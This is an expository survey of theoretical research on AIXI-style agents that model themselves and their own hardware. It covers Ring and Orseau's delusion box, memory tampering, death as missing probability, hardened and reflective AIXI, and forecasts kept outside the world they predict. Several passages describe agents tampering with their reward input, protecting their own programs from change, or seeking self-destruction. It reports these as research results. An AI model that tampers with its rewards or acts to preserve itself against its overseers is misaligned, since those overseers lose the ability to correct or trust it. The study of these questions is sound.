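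Ring and Orseau added a *delusion box*, which is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before receiving them, such as access to the wiring of its reward sensor. They argue that a reward maximizer will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If the agent's average reward without the box is *r*, it will do so at the latest when its confidence passes 1/(2 − *r*), which is two thirds when *r* is 0.5.

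Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which a reward maximizer has a delusion box and a vulnerable program, which is either the original or a "simpleton" that always takes one default action. They argue that if the agent knows its environment, it will behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact. The box can fix the reward at its maximum forever, so the agent can lose reward only by losing the program that operates the box. It therefore has a reason to protect the machinery of its own thought, which Bensinger complained that AIXI lacks.

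The result assumes an agent that already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau only expect that an agent that has to learn it will end up the same way. In the full model, an infinitely fast external device runs whatever program the environment returns. The environment can erase or replace the program, but the processor cannot overheat, slow down or lose power. The model could represent a single miscalculation by the processor only as a program that changes for one cycle and then changes back.

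They use such a change to show another cost. In one environment, action 0 makes the world delete the agent's program for one step and then restore it, while action 1 is safe. An agent that only wants to keep its program will eventually stop trying action 0, so if the danger then disappears, it will never find out. A reasoner that understands threats to itself can therefore be a worse explorer, which is the opposite of the failure the anvil illustrates.

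### A memory that the world can rewrite

AIXI treats its history as an exact record. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), the environment supplies the agent's entire memory in every cycle and may have altered it, but it cannot alter the agent's program. Orseau and Ring ask whether an agent with unlimited computing power could detect that its memory had been altered.

The agent could sometimes detect tampering, because a memory of an action that its policy would never have taken after the recorded observations must be false. But the environment can tamper without leaving such evidence. Suppose it repeatedly interacts normally for ten cycles, then cuts the last five from the agent's memory and changes the last observation that remains. After 1,000 cycles it has tampered 100 times, and the agent remembers a history of 500 cycles in which every action is one it would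 have taken.

A reliable watch would reveal missing cycles, but the environment can also forge a history of the right length if it can compute what the agent would have done in that history. Orseau and Ring argue that reward maximizers and prediction seekers are easy to fool because, in some environments, their behavior eventually becomes computable. The environment can then switch between two complete false pasts, one all zeros and the other all ones. Orseau and Ring think a knowledge seeker can be fooled only a finite number of times, since no environment can keep predicting its actions, although they admit a gap in that argument. Encrypting the memory would help only in worlds that let the agent write to its own memory.

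Their one proof about performance shows that in some environments AIXI can do arbitrarily worse than an agent that chooses actions at random. Suppose the environment gives the agent the same memory after each of its first two actions and records the second action. From then on, it gives reward 0 and the same memory again whenever the agent repeats that action, and reward 1 otherwise. A deterministic agent, such as AIXI, does the same thing whenever it has the same memory, so it gets reward 0 every time. With two actions available, an agent that tosses a coin gets 0.5 on average.

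An agent that knows its memory may be false does not even know how many cycles have passed. Orseau and Ring first treat the case that bears most directly on a scientist AI, a passive predictor that takes no actions. They assign the current memory state *m* the probability

$$\rho^{*}(m)=\sum_{q}w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,U(q)_t=m}\gamma_t$$

where *q* is a possible world, *w* its starting weight, and *U*(*q*)ₜ the memory that *q* produces at step *t*. The γₜ are weights on the steps, and Γ is their sum. A world counts for more if it produces this memory often and early.

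For example, suppose two worlds start with equal weight and step *t* has weight 1/2ᵗ. One world produces *m* at every step, and the other produces it only at step 3. The probability of *m* is 1 in the first world and 1/8 in the second, so the predictor should believe with probability 8/9 that it is in the first. If the weights were instead spread evenly over the first 1,000 steps, that probability would be 99.9%. The data give no reason to prefer either weighting. Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no canonical way to assign these probabilities. That would be a loss compared with Solomonoff's predictor, whose guarantees assume an intact record of the data.

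The problem is harder when the agent can act. To evaluate an action, the agent must simulate itself in the next cycle, when it will not know its past. The simulated agent must consider every past that could have led to its memory, and the choices in each of those pasts depend on an expected future. This creates a regress, which Orseau and Ring avoid by averaging over every sequence of actions that any policy could have taken.

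### An agent that the world computes

The last step puts the computation itself into the world. Orseau and Ring do this in two stages in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In the first, a *space-embedded* agent keeps its code and memory in the environment, but an outside device still runs the code. Such an agent can in principle predict, for instance, that people will give it new sensors or better code. Orseau and Ring state that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine cannot predict this even in principle. The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself after proving that the change is an improvement.

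A *space-time-embedded* agent has no outside device, because the environment runs the code as part of its own dynamics. The definition is short:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi_1\,:\,\ell(\pi_1)\le l}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\Big]$$

Here π₁ is the agent's initial program, at most *l* bits long, and πₜ is what that program has become by step *t*. The formula has no actions or percepts, and its only maximization is over the initial program. Once that program is chosen, physics determines everything that follows. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a square of cells with a "heart" pattern in it, and its utility is 1 for each step in which the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial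 square is the one that dodges or repels them longest.

This model can represent what AIXI leaves out. Its ρ can include a falling anvil, a hot processor, a flipped bit in memory and the time a calculation takes. The programmer can also value a program partly by how well it maintains or improves the device it runs on.

Orseau and Ring note that once an environment contains the agent's code, no reward-maximizing agent can match the long-run performance of every other agent in all environments. For each agent, there is an environment that detects it and gives it no reward, but gives every other agent the maximum. After the first step, it may also become unclear what counts as the agent or as its death.

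A larger difficulty for the anvil problem is that the definition ranks programs without explaining how a good one would reason about itself. Orseau and Ring say openly that the framework "circumvents" self-reference. It computes each program's value in the world and picks the best, which may or may not model itself. The knowledge about hardware that AIXI lacks therefore has to be in ρ, the designer's model of the world. If ρ omits cosmic rays, the best program need not have any defense against them. Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about ρ.

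*Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines agents that do reason about themselves. In its model, which is similar, an agent approves a change to itself only after finding a proof about that change. If the agent's reasoning system is too powerful, the system is inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but if the system is too weak, the agent cannot approve obviously good ones. Placing the agent in the world therefore doesn't settle how its beliefs about itself should work.

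### Death as missing probability

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found a notion of death already present in unmodified AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses are semimeasures, which means that the probabilities they give to the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. If a hypothesis gives percept A probability 0.6 and percept B probability 0.3 after some history, the other 0.1 belongs to no percept. The three researchers interpret it as a 10% chance that the agent dies.

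AIXI needs semimeasures because no general method can identify in advance the programs that will stop printing symbols, so nobody can remove them from the class. Martin and colleagues define the *instantaneous measure loss* of an environment ν after history *h* and action *a* as

$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

and say that an agent dies in its true environment μ when μ produces no percept. This fits the formalism well. A policy computes its next action from a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept comes, there is no next action. The definition is also general, because for any sequence of death probabilities there is some semimeasure that has exactly those losses.

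An alternative definition treats death as a state in which the agent receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. Martin and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent for a value-maximizing agent if the death state gives a reward of 0. They convert one definition into the other by adding a special death percept and assigning it exactly the missing probability. Every policy keeps the same value because the added terms are all multiplied by 0.

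In the example, suppose A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0.5. The expected reward for the next cycle is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the death percept adds 0.1 × 0 = 0. Rescaling the probabilities of A and B to add up to 1 would make them 2/3 and 1/3. The expected reward would then rise to about 0.83, because the hypothesis would no longer include death or the reward lost by dying.

The theorem supports the commenters who said in 2014 that an agent can behave sensibly about death without a concept of it. Martin and colleagues likewise say that an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it.

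### Shifting the rewards

Adding the same number to every reward usually does not change an agent's choices. But AIXI's implicit reward for death stays at 0 when the other rewards shift. Martin and colleagues work out the consequences for AIμ, an agent that plans like AIXI but knows its true environment μ from the start. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

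Suppose again that 100 cycles remain and that lever A gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle. Living is worth 50 and death is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers lever A's reward to −0.5 and the value of living to −50, but death is still worth 0, so the agent kills itself. If the model had an explicit death state whose reward also dropped by 1, death would be worth −100 and the agent would again prefer to live.

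Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level, and designers would not have to specify or enforce a condition for its destruction. They add that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard and that it is hard to give one a relatively safe way to destroy itself. The theorems also assume that the agent knows which action is fatal. An AIXI agent with false beliefs about anvils could seek death without predicting that a falling anvil would kill it.

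### Why survival looks like safety

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its world is without ever observing its own death. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment μ with μ_norm, a rescaled version that gives percepts the same relative probabilities but in which the agent never dies. Whenever the agent survives a cycle that carried some risk of death, μ_norm has given the new percept a higher probability than μ did. The weight AIXI gives μ relative to μ_norm therefore falls with every risk it survives, and can never rise.

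For example, let a machine start with equal weight on two worlds, one with a 1% risk of death each day and the other with no risk. After *n* days of survival, the weight on the risky world is

$$w_n=\frac{0.99^{\,n}}{1+0.99^{\,n}}$$

Since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.366, the weight on the risky world falls from 50% to about 27% after 100 days. After 365 days it is about 2.5%, and the machine's estimate of its risk on the next day has dropped from 0.5% to about 0.025%. If the machine is in the risky world, the true risk is still 1%, so it underestimates the danger by a factor of 40.

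These numbers follow from correct reasoning. If 1,000 machines start in each world, then after 100 days all 1,000 in the safe world are still running, along with about 366 in the risky one, so about 27% of the survivors are in the risky world. A survivor that assigns a 27% probability to being in the risky world is well calibrated. But its record contains no failures of its own, so it cannot learn the risk as an engineer could by counting breakdowns across the whole group.

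Martin and colleagues also prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying in the next cycle tends to 0 for the actions it takes, however risky the world is. With a constant daily risk of 1%, only about 2.6% of machines would last a year, so very few would survive long enough for their estimate to approach 0. The result is more worrying for rare dangers, which a machine can survive for a long time by luck.

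The theorem is weaker for actions that AIXI does not take. Martin and colleagues describe a world in which action *a* is always safe and action *a*′ means jumping off a cliff. If AIXI never jumps, it learns nothing about the cliff from surviving, and it may go on believing that jumping would kill it. They conclude that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal.

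### What this changes in the dispute over AIXI

Bensinger had claimed that AIXI expects its percepts to go on forever. This is close to a theorem about what AIXI comes to expect, at least for the actions it takes. Bensinger attributed the expectation to a lack of hypotheses in which percepts stop, but AIXI's class contains such hypotheses, and the expectation comes from having survived.

His argument from program length, which Cyan disputed, holds up better. The cliff example shows that, as long as nobody drops the anvil, survival does not change the relative weights of a program in which the anvil ends the percepts and one in which it does not. What AIXI predicts about anvils therefore depends on its starting weights, which Martin and colleagues do not calculate. When they assume that AIXI never jumps, they assume that programs with deadly cliffs already have enough weight to prevent it.

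Survival can also reduce the advantage that Cyan claimed for ordinary physics. Suppose a program needs 20 extra bits to exempt one computer from ordinary physics, so it starts with about a millionth of the weight of the program without the exemption. If the machine runs an unavoidable 1% risk of destruction each day, each day it survives raises the exempting program's weight by about 1% relative to the other's. After about 1,380 days, or less than four years, the two weights are equal. An AIXI that began with sound views about its own mortality could lose them in this way.

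The missing probability, or measure loss, is a number assigned to a history and an action, so it does not tie death to any particular machine. An anvil, a cut cable and a program that stops producing output for no physical reason can all result in the same number. A hypothesis may simulate a whole room and stop printing percepts when a certain wire goes dead, so that the end of the percepts does depend on a machine. But that machine still does not compute AIXI's choices, which the hypothesis receives as input.

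Measure loss also does not represent corruption, because a corrupted agent keeps receiving percepts and no probability is missing. Martin and colleagues' agent is a fixed policy applied to a true history, as in Hutter's original. Ring and Orseau's models do represent corruption, because the program or memory that comes back can differ from the one the agent had. They can do so only because their definitions include the connection between agent and world. Neither Ring and Orseau nor Martin and colleagues show that AIXI could learn that connection from its percepts.

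Several of these results do not apply to a system that takes no actions. The equivalence between missing probability and a death state concerns the value of policies, so it requires rewards. Three other results require both actions and rewards: the switch between self-preservation and suicide, the reward maximizer behaving like the survival agent, and a coin-flipping agent outperforming deterministic agents. Checking a memory against one's own policy requires recorded actions, though a predictor could perhaps store its past predictions and recompute them.

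The survival effect is Bayesian updating on the fact that data are still arriving, so it also occurs in a predictor that has no actions or rewards but treats its own continued running as evidence. A passive predictor also remains uncertain about its memory. A world can single out a predictor just as it can single out an agent. If the world contains the predictor's code, it can compute the forecast and then print the symbol with the lower predicted probability.

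Records of other machines would only partly help such a predictor. If it sees 1% of a large group of identical computers fail every day, it can rule out the hypothesis that computers never fail. It cannot rule out the hypothesis that every computer except its own can fail, because the records would be the same if its own could fail too. The exemption makes this hypothesis longer, which is its only disadvantage, and each day the predictor's computer survives reduces that disadvantage a little.

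## 2024 to 2025: whether AIXI can learn about its own hardware from tampering

Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo whom Hutter advises, was not convinced. Hutter argued that people believed in an immaterial soul for most of history and mostly got along fine. Wyeth pointed out that people can discover their mistake. When a surgeon's electrode changes what a patient does, the patient can conclude that the brain does the thinking. They disagreed about whether the same experiment would teach AIXI anything. By 2024 they had traced the disagreement to their different assumptions about how AIXI behaves after an action it would not have chosen.

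### After an action that AIXI did not choose

Hutter defines AIXI as the policy with the highest expected reward. This determines what AIXI does after any history its own policy can produce, but not after other histories, because a policy loses no expected reward by acting foolishly after a move it never makes. The gap does not matter for an undamaged machine, but tampering with a machine's circuits may put such a move in its record. The definition must therefore also specify what AIXI does after those histories before anyone can say what it would learn from tampering.

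The obvious way to fill it is for AIXI to update on the actions and percepts that actually occurred and choose the best action from there. Wyeth compares this agent, naive AIXI, to someone who watches a clumsy friend play a video game and is then handed the controller. The watcher doesn't treat the friend's blunders as evidence about the rules of the game. Similarly, if an electrode makes naive AIXI choose badly, it will afterwards treat those choices as somebody else's mistakes.

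Wyeth and Hutter devised an alternative in which AIXI ignores the record of its actions and works out what they should have been. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, calls this agent hardened AIXI, after the hardening of electronics against radiation. It starts from the first cycle and computes

$$a^{*}_t(e)=\pi\big(a^{*}_1e_1\,a^{*}_2e_2\ldots a^{*}_{t-1}e_{t-1}\big)$$

Here π is AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, and *a*\*ₜ is the action this policy would have taken in cycle *t*, given the percepts that actually arrived. Hardened AIXI chooses its next action as if it had taken the actions *a*\* in every earlier cycle.

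Suppose a robot decides to reach with its right arm, but an engineer is holding a magnet near one of its circuits and the left arm moves. The robot's camera records this. Naive AIXI's history reads "left, and the left arm moved", as any hypothesis about arms would predict. Hardened AIXI has to explain why the left arm moved, because its history reads "right, and the left arm moved", and the magnet is a good candidate. It treats the mismatch between what it would have done and what it sees itself do as a fact about the world.

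One of the AIXI researchers who read Bensinger's draft in 2014 said that AIXI would cope with a fault that swapped its arms. That is true of hardened AIXI, but naive AIXI would have the wrong arm in its record and detect nothing unusual.

Recomputing does not make AIXI fundamentally harder to approximate. Once the approximation to the first action has settled, the second can settle, and so on. The time it takes grows by a factor of about *t*, so after 1,000 cycles hardened AIXI needs about 1,000 times as long as naive AIXI. (The same recomputation could serve as a check on a system that only answers questions.)

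Wyeth suspects people are closer to the hardened version. They hear the words they say and see their hands move, but these are percepts. A separate memory of the earlier decision is hard to find, and people may reconstruct it afterwards. He does not claim this argument is rigorous.

### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth made the idea exact by describing the tampering as a function. Action corruption, *f*, takes the action that the policy intends, along with everything that has happened so far, and gives the probability of each action that the machine might actually perform. If *a* stands for intended actions and *a*′ for performed ones, a machine that runs policy π under corruption *f* performs *a*′ₜ with probability

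$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}e_{<t})=\sum_{a_t}f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}a_t,\,e_{<t})\;\pi(a_t\mid a'_{<t}e_{<t})$$

The subscript <*t* means "in all cycles before *t*". The corruption can also be moved to the other side of the boundary, into the environment. Given a true environment μ, the extended environment is

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}a_i,\,e_{<i})$$

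This environment receives the intended actions, scrambles them according to *f*, and responds to the result as μ would. In the video game analogy, a friend in another room has hacked the connection and sometimes changes the button presses, which to the player is part of the game. If programs can compute *f* and approximate μ, the extended environment belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class.

The theorem equates two probabilities. One is the probability that hardened AIXI, running on a corrupted machine in the true environment, receives a given string of percepts. The other is the probability that an intact AIXI receives the same string in the extended environment:

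$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{hard}}}(a'e_{1:t})=(\mu_f)^{\pi}\big(a^{*}(e)\,e_{1:t}\big)$$

The superscripts name the policy that interacts with each environment. The proof starts with the joint probability of one string of percepts and one string of performed actions. This is the probability that μ gives those percepts after those actions, multiplied in every cycle by the chance that the machine performs that cycle's action. That chance is a sum over all the actions the policy might have intended. But hardened AIXI's intention depends only on the percepts, so each cycle has one intended action, *a*\*, and the sum has a single term. Summing over all strings of performed actions then gives the definition of μ_f with *a*\* as its input. Since *a*\* is also what an intact AIXI would choose in μ_f after those percepts, the two sides are equal. The proof fails for naive AIXI because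 its intentions also depend on the actions the machine has already performed, so no single sequence of intentions fits every string of performed actions.

Suppose a machine acts for one cycle. Its right arm picks up a part with probability 0.8 and its left with probability 0.3, and a fault sends the wrong arm one time in ten. If the corrupted machine selects its right arm, it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. An intact machine that selects the right arm in the extended environment has the same probability of success.

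Because the percepts include the rewards, the two agents also earn the same expected reward. Wyeth concludes that hardened AIXI deals optimally with computable corruption, meaning that it does as well as AIXI would in the extended environment. AIXI would still have to learn what the corruption is there, and could destroy itself in the process. The theorem holds for any deterministic policy, but AIXI's large hypothesis class makes it likely to discover *f*.

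The recomputation also requires the agent's memory of its percepts to be intact. An environment that rewrites memory, like the ones Orseau and Ring studied, would lead hardened AIXI to a false *a*\*. If a fault erases part of that memory, no program can compute *f* exactly, so the extended environment is outside AIXI's environment class.

### From a magnet to an anvil

Wyeth's answer to the anvil problem adds a training phase to the theorem. Before giving the machine powerful limbs, engineers show it plenty of data about the outside world and disturb its circuits in harmless ways. The disturbances follow the laws of physics, which AIXI is learning anyway, so a description of the corruption that uses those laws can be short.

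For example, suppose that once the physics is known, it takes 60 bits to say where the robot's circuits are and how their voltages steer its arms. A rival hypothesis lists each kind of disturbance separately, at 15 bits per kind. After four kinds (magnet, heat, a loose wire, a drop in voltage), the two hypotheses are equally long. After ten, the list needs 150 bits, so the physical account has 2⁹⁰ times its weight. The physical account also predicts what happens if the circuits are crushed, which the list does not cover. AIXI will conclude that after the anvil falls, its choices may never reach its arms again and its reward may be zero forever, so it will leave the anvil alone.

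Bensinger had objected that AIXI's training could not safely include changes to its reasoning. It now seems possible to include temporary changes, because the machine recomputes its choices after the engineer has removed the magnet. The argument also helps with the case in which the machine cuts out its own processor because the processor seems to do nothing. Hardened AIXI will have seen that its choices stop having their usual effects when someone disturbs those circuits.

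If the physics of the circuits explains every movement of the arms, however, AIXI could decide that its choices never matter and that it is only watching. Wyeth replies that a physical model will predict those movements badly, because no hypothesis in AIXI's class can compute what AIXI will choose. The hypothesis that the arms do what AIXI chooses predicts the movements perfectly as long as the machine works. If a physical model gives each movement a probability of 0.7, then after 100 movements the odds against it have grown by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁵. During brain surgery the physical model does better, so AIXI learns to rely on each hypothesis in the right circumstances. The argument assumes, without proof, that AIXI's class can combine the hypotheses in this way and that the combination has reasonable weight at the start.

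Wyeth concedes other limits. A real machine would only approximate AIXI, so recomputing its earlier choices with more computing power would make some of them look wrong. It might treat those choices as corrupted and conclude that more computing power means less corruption, which would be a correct reason to want better hardware. Wyeth could not prove that this happens, because the approximations may not converge smoothly. Hardened AIXI also learns about its hardware only when something interferes with its performance. It might never suspect that it is part of the universe just from seeing computers, though Wyeth could not think of a case where this would matter in practice. It also seems unable to do anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from being one particular observer in one particular place.

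Commenters objected that Hutter's comparison with people leaves out pain. One pointed to people born unable to feel pain, who blind themselves, jump off roofs to impress their friends, or walk on an injured foot until a surgeon has to remove it. On this view, people have never solved the anvil problem by reasoning. Wyeth agreed that a penalty for damage would be wise, and that without one the engineers would have to protect AIXI while it learned. But he thought training by tampering would ideally be enough for a sufficiently capable agent. Another commenter doubted that anyone could explain to AIXI what its body is, since AIXI starts without assuming any particular physics. Wyeth answered that nobody has to, because the designers only choose which sensors lower the reward, and AIXI can receive the penalty long before it understands the cause.

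The evidence from people who feel no pain is strong against Hutter's comparison but weaker against Wyeth's proposal, because it shows only that knowledge of physiology often fails to restrain people. People can ignore what they know because they are careless or want to impress someone, but AIXI maximizes expected reward, so it will not pick up the anvil if it gives enough weight to the right hypothesis.

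Harmless tampering teaches a machine about damage but gives it little information about upgrades, which were the subject of another comment. An approximate AIXI with a rough model of itself can predict what losing computing power would do by simulating a weaker version of itself, but it cannot simulate a stronger one. If it considers making itself ten times smarter, and letting the result do the same again, it can at best extrapolate a trend. Wyeth thought this a good point and called it an open question whether his version of AIXI can pursue more computing power.

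### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

Hardened AIXI still treats its choices as coming from outside the world. A more direct repair is to let AIXI predict its own actions the same way it predicts its percepts. People had long assumed this would fail, but Wyeth looked for a proof and could not find one. Wyeth and Hutter investigated the question in their May 2025 paper.

They call the agent joint AIXI. Hutter's original mixture contains programs that receive actions and print percepts. Joint AIXI uses Solomonoff's mixture, ξ_U, whose programs print the whole interleaved sequence *a*₁*e*₁*a*₂*e*₂ and so on. To forecast the result of an action, it asks how the sequence would continue if that action came next:

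$$\xi^{U}(e_t\mid h,a_t)=\frac{\xi_U(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)}$$

where *h* is the history so far. Joint AIXI then picks actions by the same row of maxima and averages as AIXI. The two differ in how the weights of their hypotheses change. In AIXI a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts, but in joint AIXI it also gains weight by predicting actions, including the one under consideration.

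Suppose joint AIXI gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, its circuits are sound and it reaches left 10% of the time. Under the second, its circuits have overheated and it reaches left 90% of the time. When it considers reaching left, the weight on overheating rises from 50% to 90%, and it uses the new weight to predict the results. Decision theorists call this evidential decision theory, because the agent treats its own possible action as evidence about the world, which ordinary AIXI does not do.

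Joint AIXI can therefore represent its actions as the output of a physical machine, but it is not guaranteed to learn to predict them. Its choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so none of the worlds it considers generates its history. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions, and ask whether joint AIXI can at least learn to predict the percepts.

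Joint AIXI can fail in the simplest possible environment, where each percept is a single bit that copies the last action. An adaptation of a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane shows that, for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the copied bit never settles at 1, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts tends to 0. For example, if it repeatedly gave the correct percept a probability of only 0.9, the product after 100 such cycles would be about 3 in 100,000. The probability that standard AIXI gives the run cannot tend to 0, because it never falls below the starting weight of the copying environment in AIXI's mixture. If that environment takes 20 bits to describe, this weight is about one in a million.

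Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities so that those for the next symbol add up to 1 removes the failure. If the environment is deterministic and never stops producing percepts, the rescaled probability of the correct next percept tends to 1, whatever actions the adversary picks.

Together, the two theorems imply that the wrong bit had almost no probability before rescaling, since rescaling brings the right bit to nearly 1. In the bad cycles, joint AIXI might give the right bit 0.6 and the wrong bit 0.0001, leaving 0.3999 missing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret missing probability as the probability of death. On that reading, joint AIXI has learned the copying rule but still gives a substantial probability to dying. Rescaling fixes the forecast by removing the missing probability, which is the formalism's only way to represent death, so it is a bad repair for an agent that needs to avoid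 being destroyed.

The damaging sequences of actions in the negative theorem exist, but no program can compute them, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. The positive theorem doesn't show how fast the agent learns, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments that involve chance. They conjecture that each mixture sometimes gives the truth far less probability than the other does, so neither is uniformly better. They think the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI is a good reason for Hutter's decision to keep actions out of the mixture.

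### A predictor inside its own hypothesis class

Joint AIXI's trouble comes from being harder to compute than its hypotheses. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) had already found a way around this in *Reflective Oracles*, while developing a version of game theory that treats the other players as an ordinary part of the environment. They imagine programs that can consult an oracle about what other programs will output, including programs that consult the same oracle. A program could ask whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half and then do the opposite, which would contradict any fixed answer. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering such questions at random. If it answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and at that threshold the oracle may give either answer.

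Researchers at MIRI used such an oracle to build a reflective AIXI, whose hypothesis class consists of programs with access to the oracle. This AIXI is no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so the class can include worlds that contain AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter think the approach is underappreciated. One such oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can make guesses about its answers that eventually settle on the right ones, although there is no general way to tell when they have settled. By this standard, reflective AIXI may be easier to approximate than the original. But many oracles satisfy the definition and none is the obvious choice, so there are many reflective AIXIs.

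In August 2025, Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor worked out these constructions in full in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. A player has a grain of truth if its beliefs give positive probability to what the other players are actually doing. The paper mostly makes explicit what a 2016 paper had left implicit. Its online announcement, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles and Grain of Truth*, also mentions an application to Self-AIXI that suggests an embedded version of AIXI. Self-AIXI, the agent in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), learns to predict its own actions and uses those predictions in place of AIXI's exhaustive planning.

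Wyeth had described such an embedded agent a month earlier under the name self-reflective AIXI. It predicts actions and percepts together, as joint AIXI does, but with a reflective oracle, so the usual guarantees of learning apply again. It also plans differently:

$$\pi^{S}(h)\in\arg\max_{a_t}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h,a_t\Big]$$

Here 𝔼 is the expected value under the agent's mixture ξ, and the γᵢ are discounts on later rewards. AIXI's formula takes a maximum over actions at every future cycle, but this one takes a maximum only over the present action. The agent predicts its later actions as it predicts any other event, so it no longer assumes that it will always choose well.

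Wyeth illustrates the difference with a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, an example suggested by Samuel Alexander. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's processor. Suppose cleaning one of these rooms earns 10 if the robot does what it planned and −5 if a flipped bit makes it drop something. The plan succeeds 40% of the time, and sweeping the corridor earns 3. Cleaning the room is therefore worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 on average. Naive AIXI values it at 10 because it assumes it will act as planned, so it keeps going back. Self-reflective AIXI learns from its record that it tends to drop things there, and sweeps the corridor instead. Hardened AIXI would learn this too.

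Wyeth prefers this example to Soares's Heating Up game, in which a hot processor makes a box destroy its prizes. He argues that if an approximate AIXI controls which computations it runs, it will learn how they affect the thermometer. If it doesn't control them, he considers the game unfair to it. He thinks the game is a real test only if the heat makes the machine take actions it did not intend.

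Hardened and self-reflective AIXI can select different actions. If someone crosses two wires so that the machine always performs action 2 when it selects action 1, hardened AIXI learns to compensate by selecting the other action. Self-reflective AIXI keeps selecting the action it would prefer to have performed. Wyeth finds this acceptable because a decision theory should identify the best action for an agent that has control. The owner of a robot with crossed wires would probably prefer the hardened version.

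Giving up the assumption of control has a drawback, which Wyeth illustrates with an example suggested by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to reach another island and could easily swim there, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0, self-reflective AIXI jumps in only if it thinks it is more likely than not to swim. Because it has never jumped, it has no evidence of what it would do in the water, and it may stay on the shore forever. AIXI would jump, because it assumes it will choose to swim. Wyeth suspects that the trade-off is inherent, since an agent built to trust its later choices cannot also learn that something might corrupt them.

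Wyeth tried to prove that an agent will choose nearly as well as AIXI if it is nearly certain of its environment and of its own decision rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof assumes that the agent correctly values actions it would not take, but the agent may undervalue them. He thinks a special kind of oracle might repair the proof, but he does not believe the theorem is true as it stands.

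One of his smaller results still holds. With a reflective oracle, an agent that starts with separate models of itself and its environment gives every history the same probability, up to a constant factor, as an agent that starts with a single joint model. The first agent can therefore learn that it is embedded, and the second can learn that for practical purposes it is not. Bensinger had thought that no amount of data could correct a Cartesian starting point, but that limitation now looks like a consequence of AIXI's particular hypothesis class.

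In November 2025 a team at Google independently reached some of the same conclusions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also has agents that predict both their percepts and their own actions. Its main technical novelty is the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that is a mixture of programs that can consult an oracle about the mixture itself. The paper proves that such a predictor exists for Solomonoff's weights, among others. A system that only forecasts could in principle use it, so worlds that contain their own predictor are no longer the obstacle that Soares described in 2015.

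Limited computing power remains an obstacle. Reflective AIXI and the reflective inductor are both computationally unbounded, while any real predictor is much smaller than the world that contains it. Wyeth no longer thinks AIXI's theory can directly address this limitation, because an agent with unlimited computation never has to ration its thinking or use a calculator. He treats side channels, such as radiation and heat, as a separate problem that an unbounded theory can still help with. Flipped bits and hot processors fall under that problem, but forecasting one's own running costs or the effects of an upgrade does not clearly do so.

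## 2017 to 2026: question-answering systems placed outside the world they model

While theorists were trying to include AIXI in its own world model, designers of question-answering systems were trying to keep theirs out. Bensinger had treated this dualism as a defect, but these designers used it as a precaution against self-fulfilling forecasts. People act on forecasts, so a forecast can change what it forecasts, and training that rewards accuracy could produce a system that chooses answers that will come true because it gave them. A system that reasons about a world in which nobody reads its answer, or in which it does not exist, cannot choose answers for that effect.

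The precaution comes in several forms, which treat the hardware differently. A world in which nobody reads the answer still contains the machine that computed it, along with its heat and electricity use, while a world without the system contains none of these. The designers wrote almost entirely about answers, so readers have to infer from each design what happens to the machine.

### An oracle that earns its reward unread

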